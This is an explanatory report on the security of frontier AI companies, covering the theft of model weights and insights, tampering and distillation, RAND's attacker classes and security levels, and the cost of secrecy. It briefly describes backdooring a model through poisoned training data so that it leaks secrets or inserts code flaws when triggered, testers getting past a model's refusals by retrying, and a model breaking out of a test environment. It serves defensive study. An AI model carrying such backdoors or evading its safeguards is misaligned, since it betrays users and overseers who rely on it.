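# The security of frontier AI companies against state and criminal intrusion

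## What AI companies hold, and who might break in

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current capability. They hold trained models, unpublished knowledge of how to build them, and large computing clusters. Criminals, rival firms and foreign intelligence services have reasons to steal some of this or tamper with it. Keeping them out is mostly ordinary computer security, of the kind a bank needs. The problem specific to AI is that so much of a company's value is in one set of files, which anyone with the right hardware can run.

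Much of the vocabulary comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and its estimates are largely their judgement. Many of the national security experts said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public, so a count of known cases would be too low.

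### Model weights

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers. Training uses an enormous amount of computation to adjust these numbers until the model gives useful answers, and the finished numbers are called the model weights. The companies with the best-known closed models generally do not publish how many weights they have, but openly released models give a fair idea. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 1.6 trillion for the larger of its two models, and the model card for *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives 2.8 trillion. Moonshot AI stores the weights in a four-bit format, half a byte each, so they should take up about 1.4 terabytes before overhead. Hyperstack, which rents out computing power, measured the actual files at about 1.56 terabytes, small enough to fit on a two-terabyte disk sold for home computers.

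Copying these files leaves the originals in place and working, so the company finds nothing missing. The copy contains every ability that training put into the model, though the thief does not get the company's later versions, customers or staff. According to RAND, the thief needs only two other things, which are hardware to run the model and its architecture, meaning the arrangement of calculations into which the numbers fit. The thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND quotes training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model. Those figures are old now, but the gap between the cost of building a model and the cost of running it is the reason to steal weights.

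Keeping a model's weights on a disk in a safe would protect them very well but make the model unusable, because the hardware has to read the weights to answer a question. *Eliminating Hidden Serialization in Multi-Node Megakernel Communication* (2026) notes that the weights of frontier models far exceed the memory of a single GPU, the type of chip that does this work. Engineers therefore spread the weights over several GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results. *WavePP* (2026), a paper on serving models faster, describes running Kimi K3 on eight GPUs in two linked machines, and *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the serving-software project vLLM, describes a run on 16 GPUs. Hyperstack gives the minimum as one server with eight of Nvidia's newest chips. A service with millions of users needs many such servers, and each group of servers holds its own copy of the weights.

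Those servers also have to be reachable, since customers send their questions over the internet. RAND lists five settings in which a company has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes isolated facilities with one-way data links, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, because these constraints would rule out most ordinary uses.

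The size of the files helps the defender somewhat. Sending 1.56 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours, and a company that monitors its outgoing traffic has a chance of noticing.

### Algorithmic insights and the other assets

The second major asset is algorithmic insights, which are knowledge of how to train or run models better. Unlike model weights, they are not protected by their size. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's companion study to the work on weights, includes methods for the main training run, techniques that improve a model afterwards, and ways of running a finished model faster or getting better answers from it. It excludes the weights themselves, raw data, and anything already public. Insights are hard to defend because a single one exists in several forms at once.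 A training recipe may be in code on a server, in a design document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, and someone can take it by copying the code, stealing the document or getting one of those people to talk. Some of the most important insights are also very compact. Participants in the workshop behind the study said that an idea as consequential as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models rest, could leak through an overheard phone call.

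Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight is useless until someone with chips, data and skilled engineers applies it. The insight, however, carries over to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make it more useful. Anyone who had stolen it before publication would have had an advantage in every model they went on to train.

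Training data is less of a secret than either. RAND points out that companies often scrape it from public sources or buy it from dealers who also sell to others, though data that a company has made or cleaned itself can be valuable. Customer data, which includes whatever people and businesses type into the models, matters to criminals and spies for the same reasons as data held by any large online service. Credentials are the passwords, keys and digital tokens that let a person or program into a system, and their value depends on what they give access to. Build systems turn source code into the software that the company runs, so anyone who controls one can secretly change any software that passes through it. The computing clusters are worth money for their computing power alone.

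### Four acts that are easy to confuse

"The company was hacked" can describe four different acts. Theft of weights means copying the model's files, which lets the intruder run the model elsewhere. Theft of know-how means taking insights without acquiring a model. Tampering means changing the weights, training data or code so that the model later behaves as the intruder wishes. The intruder may take nothing, and the damage is in the company's own product. Unauthorised use means running the model on the company's machines without permission, for instance by using a stolen employee login to reach an unreleased model. No files leave, and the company can end the access as soon as it finds out. Good defences against one of these acts can be poor against another. For example, a strict limit on outgoing data hinders the theft of weights but does nothing about a corrupted training set.

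One of these acts can also help accomplish another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a model to steal know-how, poisoning its training data so that the finished model leaks insights when triggered. They also note that stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. Other cases fall just outside the four acts. A paying customer who gets a model to break its safety rules misuses legitimate access, which RAND treats as a separate problem from theft. An intruder who takes over a cluster to mine cryptocurrency steals computing time and may never access a model.

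Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, copies some of that model's abilities without copying its weights, and it requires no break-in. Companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can distill someone else's model by sending it large numbers of questions and keeping the answers, perhaps in breach of the terms of service, through accounts that look like any customer's. RAND lists distillation among its routes of attack on weights because its scope includes mimicry as well as theft. It is better to separate the two when judging how well a company keeps intruders out, because a company with flawless network security could still lose abilities through distillation.

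Some developers release their weights deliberately, as Moonshot AI did on 27 July 2026 when it published the full Kimi K3 weights for anyone to download. RAND observes that guarding particular copies serves no purpose after such a release. The developer still has its unpublished insights, customer data and next model to protect, and its users still need to know that nobody has altered the files they download.

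### The attackers

Criminals want money, which they can get by demanding a ransom for stolen or locked data, selling customer records, or selling whatever else they find to someone better able to use it. Their resources vary widely. RAND describes a capable individual working opportunistically as having several weeks and up to $10,000, and the best-known criminal groups as having roughly ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million for one operation.

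An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose access is taken over by someone else. A company's systems may record the same account activity in either case. Insiders act out of grievance or for money, and sometimes under pressure. RAND's lists of methods include bribery, extortion, seduction and placing a recruit through the normal hiring process. An insider has far less money and expertise than a criminal group, but needs less because they already have access. An employee who says too much at a conference is harder to classify, because she gives away an insight without misusing her access. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human sources, including careless talk, as their top concern. That ranking reflects the opinions of a small group and covers only the loss of insights, and nobody has published a count of actual losses that could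 confirm it.

Competitors probably want know-how more than weights. If a company sold access to a stolen model, the product itself could reveal the theft, whereas a stolen training method would be hard to detect in a new model. Competitors can also gain know-how legally by hiring researchers. Those researchers are entitled to use their general skill in a new job, but the line between that skill and a former employer's secrets is often hard to draw.

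State intelligence services have the widest aims. They may want a model for their own government's use, or methods that let their country's developers do more with fewer chips. They may also want to learn what a rival state will soon be able to do, or to sabotage that state's efforts. RAND compares an ordinary operation by a leading service to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million, and estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 of these a year. It compares each of such a state's few top-priority operations to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND uses comparisons like these to sort all attackers into five classes of operational capacity. The United States Department of Defense alone budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and estimates of North Korea's spending range from $400 million to $800 million.

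Even these sums understate what a state can do. A tool for breaking into a web browser might cost $500,000 to develop, but an intelligence service that already has one can reuse it for very little. States can also intercept communications and give their agents legal cover. RAND considers a company considerably harder to defend if it is located in a country whose intelligence services act against domestic firms. The types of attacker can also overlap, since a state can recruit an insider or use a criminal group's tools.

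A model breaking out of a test environment differs from an outsider breaking in, because the breakout starts with the company's own system.

### An intrusion in outline

A state service that wants the weights of an unreleased model must first get into the company's systems. One common way is social engineering, which means deceiving a person into giving access, for example with a message that imitates the company's login page. Another is to use an exposed password or a software flaw that the company has not yet repaired, although a fix exists. A better-equipped attacker may have a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker knows of it or has fixed it. An attacker may also compromise software or equipment that the company buys from a supplier. Many intruders succeed without zero-days, although these get the most attention. The experts in the insights study judged that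 even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials and faulty configurations or use social engineering, since these methods depend mainly on the defender's mistakes.

The first machine an intruder compromises is seldom the one he needs. A laptop in the sales department has no route to the model weights, and RAND's scoring does not count capturing a random device without useful permissions as a success. The intruder therefore looks for credentials on the first machine, uses them to reach others (lateral movement), and tries to gain administrator powers for an ordinary account (privilege escalation). He will usually also prepare ways to return in case he loses his original way in (persistence). An insider can skip many of these steps.

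An intruder who reaches a system that can read the weights still has to exfiltrate them, which means moving them out of the company's systems without permission. This requires getting more than a terabyte of data past whatever monitoring the company has. Exfiltrating an insight may require only a few pages of text or a photograph of a screen. An intruder who wants to alter a model doesn't need to exfiltrate anything, but must be able to change files as well as read them. One who only wants to use the model needs just a working login.

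Real operations chain several techniques in this way, so blocking one may stop the whole attack or only make the attacker take another route. RAND's 2024 study lists 38 techniques for stealing weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and warns that strong protection against one category leaves a company exposed to the others.

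## Why a stolen or altered model would matter

A company that loses a copy of its weights still has the original, so any harm has to come from what the thief does with the copy. The argument that this harm would be serious has four premises:

1. The thief can run the model.
2. The developer's safeguards no longer work on the stolen copy.
3. The model gives the thief abilities that he could not get otherwise.
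4. If the thief is a rival developer, or a state that supports one, the theft shrinks the victim's lead and so the time it can spend on caution.

In the first three arguments, theft leads to misuse, such as computer break-ins that the developer would have blocked. In the fourth, theft could cause harm even if the thief never attacks anyone. RAND called the weights a developer's "crown jewels" in 2024 because they are the product of its spending on data, algorithms and computation. Tampering needs a separate argument, because an altered model stays with its owner.

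### Running a stolen model

Kimi K3 is a useful test case because its requirements are public. According to the chipmaker AMD, its weights take up about 205 gigabytes on each GPU when spread over eight. The model also needs working memory, one component of which adds about 14.5 gigabytes per GPU for a single text of a million tokens. According to Spheron, which rents out GPUs, a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has about 743 gigabytes left after loading the weights, while one with eight B200 chips is about 25 gigabytes too small. Four servers with eight older H100 chips each can also run the model.

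The price of hardware prevents very few thieves from running a stolen model. In November 2026 Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for the eight B300s and $70.40 for the 32 H100s, at its cheaper rate for machines that a customer can lose at short notice. At the lower price, RAND's capable individual, with $10,000, could run Kimi K3 for about a week, and a criminal group with $1 million could run it for two years. The best closed models may be larger than Kimi K3, but the group could run even a model that needed ten times the hardware for eleven weeks.

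Software is probably a bigger obstacle for criminals. Moonshot AI wants people to run Kimi K3, and projects such as vLLM have written programs that run it. Nobody has done this for a stolen closed model, so the thief must also take the company's own serving code or work out the architecture from the files. An intelligence service can assign a team of engineers to this work. A ransomware gang may lack people with the right experience, though it could sell the files to someone who has them. Renting GPUs also leaves payment records and puts the stolen files on another firm's machines.

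States face a different limit. They could use a stolen model for espionage but may lack the chips to offer it as widely as its owner does. One server is enough to look for software flaws or plan an intrusion, but Northflank, another hosting company, reports that Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for production use. A government that wanted to give a stolen model to its ministries and industries would need many such clusters. China's developers are already short of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing at more than ten times that of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

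### Safeguards on a stolen copy

A developer that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse, filter questions and answers, ban customers and withdraw the model. These measures depend on requests passing through machines the developer controls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently loses the ability to use them when it publishes a model's weights. The developer also cannot use them on a stolen copy.

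Training builds refusals into a model's weights, so a thief copies them along with everything else. AISI considers refusals often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights, since they can train the model further. Sometimes further training is unnecessary. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past this by retrying the task a few times.

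A developer could instead leave a dangerous ability out of the model, since a thief cannot easily restore what the model never learned. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio might make openly released models safer. This kind of approach could suit knowledge about biological weapons, which few customers need. It suits cyber ability much less well, because skill at finding flaws in software is close to ordinary programming skill, and a model sold to defenders has to contain it.

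An unreleased model may have few safeguards for a thief to remove. The company has less reason to make it refuse requests from its own researchers, and may not yet have built the filters for a public service.

### What the thief could get without stealing

One objection is that the thief could soon have got a similar open-weight model for free. Epoch AI measured the delay using an index that combines scores on many standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six when they required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the earlier model's.

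Results for cyber ability are similar. AISI found that the best open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. One AISI test simulates a company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model less than seven months older. Such a run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

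Its successor GLM-5.3 can already do real damage. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, describes a test in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. A criminal who can download such a model has less reason to break into a well-defended company.

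Rivals can also distill a model instead of stealing it. They can train their own model directly on the stronger model's answers, and can also use the stronger model to clean training data or grade their model's attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, collects the American companies' accusations. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By an outside estimate, those exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, while the set of worked examples used to train DeepSeek's R1 model contained perhaps 6.4 billion.

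Sceptics can also argue that a serious rival should want a company's methods more than its model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call some insights more strategically valuable than any single model, because an insight helps to build every later model. They cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On this view, the weights lose value over time, and a company that guards them while its researchers talk freely has its priorities wrong.

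### How much the alternatives leave out

The estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are probably too low. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising the public scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. Part of that difference may come from how the private tests are run, since testers often use open models through outside hosting firms, some of which may run the models badly. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, supports the general point, having found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

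In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Epoch AI's October 2026 figure for cyber ability is six to seven months, at the lower end of his range. Axios points out that ten weeks after Amodei's estimate, Moonshot AI released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. That seems to suggest a smaller gap, but general benchmarks don't measure cyber ability.

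More important, these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. If open models trail public ones by four months, and a company uses a better model internally for three months before releasing it, a thief who takes that model on its first day of internal use gains about seven months over open models. With the larger estimate of the public gap, the gain is closer to eleven months. Nobody outside the companies knows how long they use models internally before release, and that period could be short.

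The few months by which open models lag closed ones can matter a great deal in computer security. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools without safeguards. Theft ends this period early for one attacker, and defenders may not notice, whereas they know the date when a developer publishes its weights. AISI declines to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

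Distillation also has limits. Epoch AI's essay compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models that its developer distilled from it. The original scored 71.5% on a set of hard science questions, a version with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation could reduce a tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold without removing it. Amodei similarly thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier but not level with it. His company loses money and customers to distillation, so any bias would probably lead him to exaggerate its effect. CNAS infers that distillation must work because competitive firms invest in it, but acknowledges that measuring the benefit directly would mean training a large model twice, with and without the distilled data.

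Rivals cannot distill an internal model because they have no way to question it. A thief who has a model's weights can distill it far more effectively than a customer can. The thief has no account that the developer can close, can ask as many questions as his hardware allows, and can read the model's step-by-step reasoning, which many American developers hide from customers to hinder distillation.

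The point about insights is partly right, but it does not show that weights are worth little. If a developer's methods are six months behind, stealing all the missing ones would make its chips about 1.7 times as productive, at the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. That is useful but far less than a tenfold gap in hardware. A rare breakthrough would be worth much more than this average. Even then, as Epoch AI's essay notes, the thief has to complete a new training run, which might take three months. Others may also rediscover the method in the meantime. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. A state with plenty of chips may well prefer to steal the methods, but one that wants a particular ability this month needs the weights.

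Stealing a model that is already on sale probably gives the thief a lead of a few months to a year over what he could get otherwise. That is a much smaller advantage than one would expect from the cost of training, but it may still be enough for a campaign of intrusions.

### The developer's lead

A company that is well ahead can test a model for longer before release, or slow its training, without falling behind. Qian, who studies Chinese AI development at the research organisation GovAI, cites Amodei's argument that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. If a theft eliminated a six-month lead, the companies would lose up to six months that they could have spent on testing.

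Theft of a single model would rarely erase the victim's entire lead. The victim keeps its staff, its chips and whatever it is training next. Anthropic, in a paper on competition with China up to 2028, calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. If that is right, the victim should pull ahead again with its next model, unless the thief steals that one too. Repeated theft would be far worse, because the thief would keep up without paying for the research.

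Qian doubts that companies and governments would use a larger lead for caution. In Washington, she asked people who wanted the United States further ahead how far would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She writes that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet people still describe China as catching up or even winning. If no lead ever feels sufficient, protecting it from thieves gains no time for safety. This is a good objection to the claim that security will make developers careful. It is less effective against the weaker claim that a lead makes caution possible, because a company unwilling to slow down when it is six months ahead is unlikely to do so when it has no lead.

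Whether the company knows about a theft also matters, because the pressure to hurry comes from what it believes about its rivals. If nobody detects the theft, the company will keep planning around a lead that has shrunk. A public theft, or even a rumour of one, could make the company hurry even if the thief has not managed to run the model.

### A model altered in place

The argument about tampering starts from the claim that an intruder can make a model behave normally except in circumstances he has chosen. The model might, for instance, insert a security flaw when it writes code for a certain customer. The owner's tests don't reveal the change, so the owner keeps trusting the model with important work. This exposes everyone who relies on the model, even though they weren't attacked themselves.

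The harm from an altered model does not depend on how far open models lag behind. The intruder needs no GPUs, does not have to smuggle out a terabyte of data, and gains nothing from a free equivalent, because he is exploiting other people's trust in this particular model. The harm therefore grows with the number of users and the access they give it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists in industry, government and civil society what most needed doing. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first for importance. This is expert opinion, and some of the authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services.

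The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the change would go unnoticed. If an intruder alters finished weights, the company can find the change at once by comparing the files with a copy it knows to be good. Poisoned training data is harder to deal with, because every version of the finished model will have learned from it, leaving no clean copy for comparison. But the intruder's change also has to survive later training and stay hidden while the company and its customers test the model, often with tests he can't predict. Sabotage meant only to ruin a training run is easier, but it is also more likely to be noticed.

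Replacing an altered model may not remove its faults, because the company may have used it to train the next one. CNAS describes developers using their existing models to write training data, remove errors from it and grade the answers of the model in training. An altered model could pass on its faults through any of these uses. The best-developed studies, RAND's work on weights and on insights, give little help in judging how likely this is, because they are mainly about keeping weights and insights confidential.

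### Three cases

A model that the public has used for a year or more may be of little use to a thief. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download from April 2026, scores 151.6, a difference well within the margin of error. Someone who stole GPT-5's weights after Kimi K2.6's release could run them and remove their refusals, but would gain very little beyond, perhaps, some knowledge of OpenAI's methods. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study of weights, told VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* in December 2023 that future models worried him more than those of the time. RAND had then published only an interim report. Tampering with an old model still matters, because a bank that uses one to process its documents depends on its integrity as much as ever.

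Suppose a company has a model with exceptional cyber ability and offers it only to vetted defenders. Theft would defeat this restriction completely, because the vetting happens on the company's servers. The thief would have an advantage until open models caught up, perhaps half a year later, and many of the flaws the model can find would still be unrepaired during that time. Criminals have as much use for such a model as states do, and one rented server may be enough to run it. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there could still fail against a well-run company, but many organisations have weaker defences. Most of the extra harm from the theft would end once open models caught up, though the damage already done may last.

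An internal model that speeds up AI research is of much less interest to criminals, unless they can sell it or it is also good at hacking. For a rival developer, it could be the most valuable model to steal. Outsiders cannot distill it, there may be no open model that matches it, and it produces better methods, so the thief would gain a source of insights as well as a model. Epoch AI's April 2026 essay described the speed-up that companies get from their own models as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and predicted that this would change within a few years. If the speed-up does become decisive, stealing such a model would shorten the victim's lead on future models as well as the present one.

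Hardware limits a developer who steals a model for AI research more than it limits other thieves. AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, and a stolen model can propose ideas much faster than a developer with few chips can test them. The developer may also have a comparable model already. MiniMax, for example, claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. Tampering with an internal research model could do more harm than stealing it, since the company may be using the model to write the code and training data for its next products. Proposals to protect internal models first are based on considerations like these.

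### What secrecy costs

If a stolen model would be dangerous because nobody else has anything as good, then its lawful owner has the same advantage, and so does any government that can give the owner orders. Strong security helps keep this power in a few hands. Theft is a poor remedy, because it gives the model to a criminal or a spy and does nothing for the public. But someone who worries about concentrated power can reasonably ask what the company will do with a model that only it can use, and who could stop it.

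Secrecy also makes that question harder to answer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central principle for protecting insights is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their work requires. Their strictest levels include isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures reduce the number of people who could leak the whole picture, but also the number who could see that something was wrong and object. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should share, and call the choice between spreading and controlling them highly contested.

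Open release has benefits that a closed service cannot fully provide. AISI lists private hosting, the freedom to adapt a model, and a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Some safety research, including work by AISI's own staff, also requires the weights. Amodei, whose business depends on closed models, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

People disagree more sharply about dangerous models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes tools that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match.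 Amodei expects biology to favour attackers even more strongly, since a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence takes years. Hugging Face is a technically skilled company, so its successful defence doesn't show that hospitals could defend themselves, and it has no bearing on biology.

A company can keep its weights secret without hiding everything else. It can publish test results, tell the public what its internal models can do, and let outside researchers query a model on the company's own servers, which is how AISI examines closed models. This answers much of the complaint about scrutiny, but research into how a model works internally still needs access to the weights, and every outsider who receives it is one more person a thief could bribe or impersonate.

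## What it means to be secure against a given attacker

A company can be secure against one attacker and vulnerable to another, so calling it secure means little without specifying the attacker. A system is secure against an attacker for a given period if the attacker would probably fail to get what they want from it in that time. Security also depends on the attacker's goal, since a defence that stops someone copying a model's weights may not stop them altering the weights.

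The period matters because attackers can try again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company defeats 95% of serious attempts to steal its weights, and that four groups try each year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 attempts over five years succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The same reasoning applies to any defence that sometimes fails. A shorter period makes the defender's task easier, and some secrets need protection only briefly. A free model caught up with GPT-5 about eight months after GPT-5's release, but the medical questions that people typed into GPT-5 may stay sensitive for the rest of their lives.

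RAND's 2024 study defines five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop attackers in the class with the same number.

### The five classes of attacker

The figures below for staff, time and money are rough upper limits for a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes for attacks on algorithmic insights.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
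|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million (far less for an insider) | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access |
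| OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several of them. A skilled criminal group is at OC2 when it attacks thousands of firms at random and at OC3 when it spends months on one firm. A company therefore has to estimate how much effort each attacker would put into targeting it in particular, and that estimate may change when the company trains a better model.

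The OC4 budget comes to $100,000 each for 100 people working for a year, which might barely cover their salaries. For a state, the last column therefore matters more than the budget.

Insiders are hard to place on a single scale of attackers. RAND puts an employee with a grudge at OC3 alongside criminal syndicates, because robust defences against the two take similar investment. But the measures overlap only partly, so a company can be well protected against one and badly against the other. Each class also has all the capacities of the classes below it, so a company that wants to stop OC4 operations has to allow for a foreign intelligence service with someone on its staff.

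### The 38 attack vectors

RAND defines an attack vector as a technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights, and lists 38 of them in nine categories. Four of these categories, containing 15 vectors, cover ordinary computer intrusion. An attacker can exploit a software flaw to run their own code on the company's machines, misuse a real employee's credentials, attack the system that checks credentials, or bypass that system, for instance by finding a second copy of the weights on a less secure server. Even software that experts have studied for years can have flaws. OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet connections, had 21 reported high-severity flaws in nine years.

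The AI-specific category has five vectors, including prompts that cause the surrounding software to run an attacker's code, and model extraction, which means working out a model's weights from its answers. A separate group of three vectors involves unusual access to data or networks, and includes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from by-products of computing such as electromagnetic emissions. The seven physical vectors range from planting a small device to a military takeover. Some are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a machine. Three more vectors go through suppliers, and the last five go through people, by means such as bribery and extortion.

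RAND generally included an attack vector if it found evidence of real use, or if most of the experts who commented thought the technique was new but likely. It included a few state techniques because several experts said real cases existed, but the evidence was not public, so outsiders cannot check those cases.

### How RAND estimated feasibility

For each vector and each class of attacker, experts rated, from 1 to 5, the likelihood that a single operation could carry out the attack. They assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences and that the attacker was the most capable in its class. The experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on draft scores, and finally debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND describes each published score as a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions, because many gave ranges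 or comments that could not be averaged.

These scores helped determine the level at which each measure belongs. A measure against a vector belongs at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. For eight vectors, every class up to OC3 scores 1 and OC4 or OC5 scores higher, so a company that worries only about criminals and disgruntled staff can ignore those vectors.

The scores are least certain for the attackers that matter most to a frontier AI company. The experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 and about ordinary computer intrusion. They disagreed much more about states and about attacks through suppliers, physical access and human sources, and especially about side-channel attacks and large stocks of zero-days. On the AI-specific vectors, they agreed mainly that the uncertainty was large. RAND warns that its scores may be too low, because it assumes that states have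 techniques its experts have never heard of. The scores may also be too high for a better-defended company, since an attack that works on an average company may fail against it.

### The five levels

The levels are cumulative, so each includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Representative measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs, internal security reviews |
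| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals | Weights only on servers, hardware keys for sensitive actions, mandatory external reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that hinder copying of weights, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Most standard state operations | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output, encryption of weights during use, four independent layers |
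| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations | A completely isolated network for weights, supervised access for everyone, very few permitted suppliers, eight independent layers |

RAND defines each security level by the attackers that a system at that level would stop. The measures listed for each level are experts' estimate of the minimum needed to stop them. A company could adopt every measure for SL3 and still fail to stop a criminal syndicate if it set one up badly, while another company might succeed with different measures. RAND therefore says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

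The definition of SL5 is also more cautious than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the relevant attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

### What separates SL3, SL4 and SL5

A company at SL2 thoroughly does what any careful technology company should do. At SL3 it has to assume that the attacker already has some access, either as an employee or through an employee's compromised laptop. It responds mainly by reducing the attack surface, which is everything an attacker can reach and try to exploit. Researchers can still use a model, but through an interface that makes its files hard to copy, and few people have permission to do more. Offices and working habits don't need to change much.

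At SL4 the company can no longer rely on software for its most important protections. A state with many zero-days can probably defeat a program that enforces a rule, so hardware has to enforce it instead. Confidential computing, for example, keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of a processor, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the weights. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this technique is valuable, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still finds gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on the server's main processor, and manufacturers do not claim to protect against physical attacks.

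SL4 also affects how a company is run. The security team needs the power to refuse when other departments want to compromise on security, and the company has to vet its investors as well as its staff.

SL5 requires that the weights, apart from copies in production use, stay on a network with no external links. If a critical system on that network breaks down, engineers must not connect an outside device to find the fault, even if the repair takes longer. Securing the public service remains an unsolved problem, because customers have to reach it. RAND recommends developing special hardware that would hold the weights and let only simple requests in and answers out.

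The number of independent security layers doubles at each step, from two to four to eight. If each layer independently stopped 70% of attacks, two would let through 9% of attacks, four about 0.8%, and eight fewer than one in 10,000. Real layers rarely fail independently. For example, if one administrator can switch off all eight, an attacker can bypass them all by recruiting that administrator.

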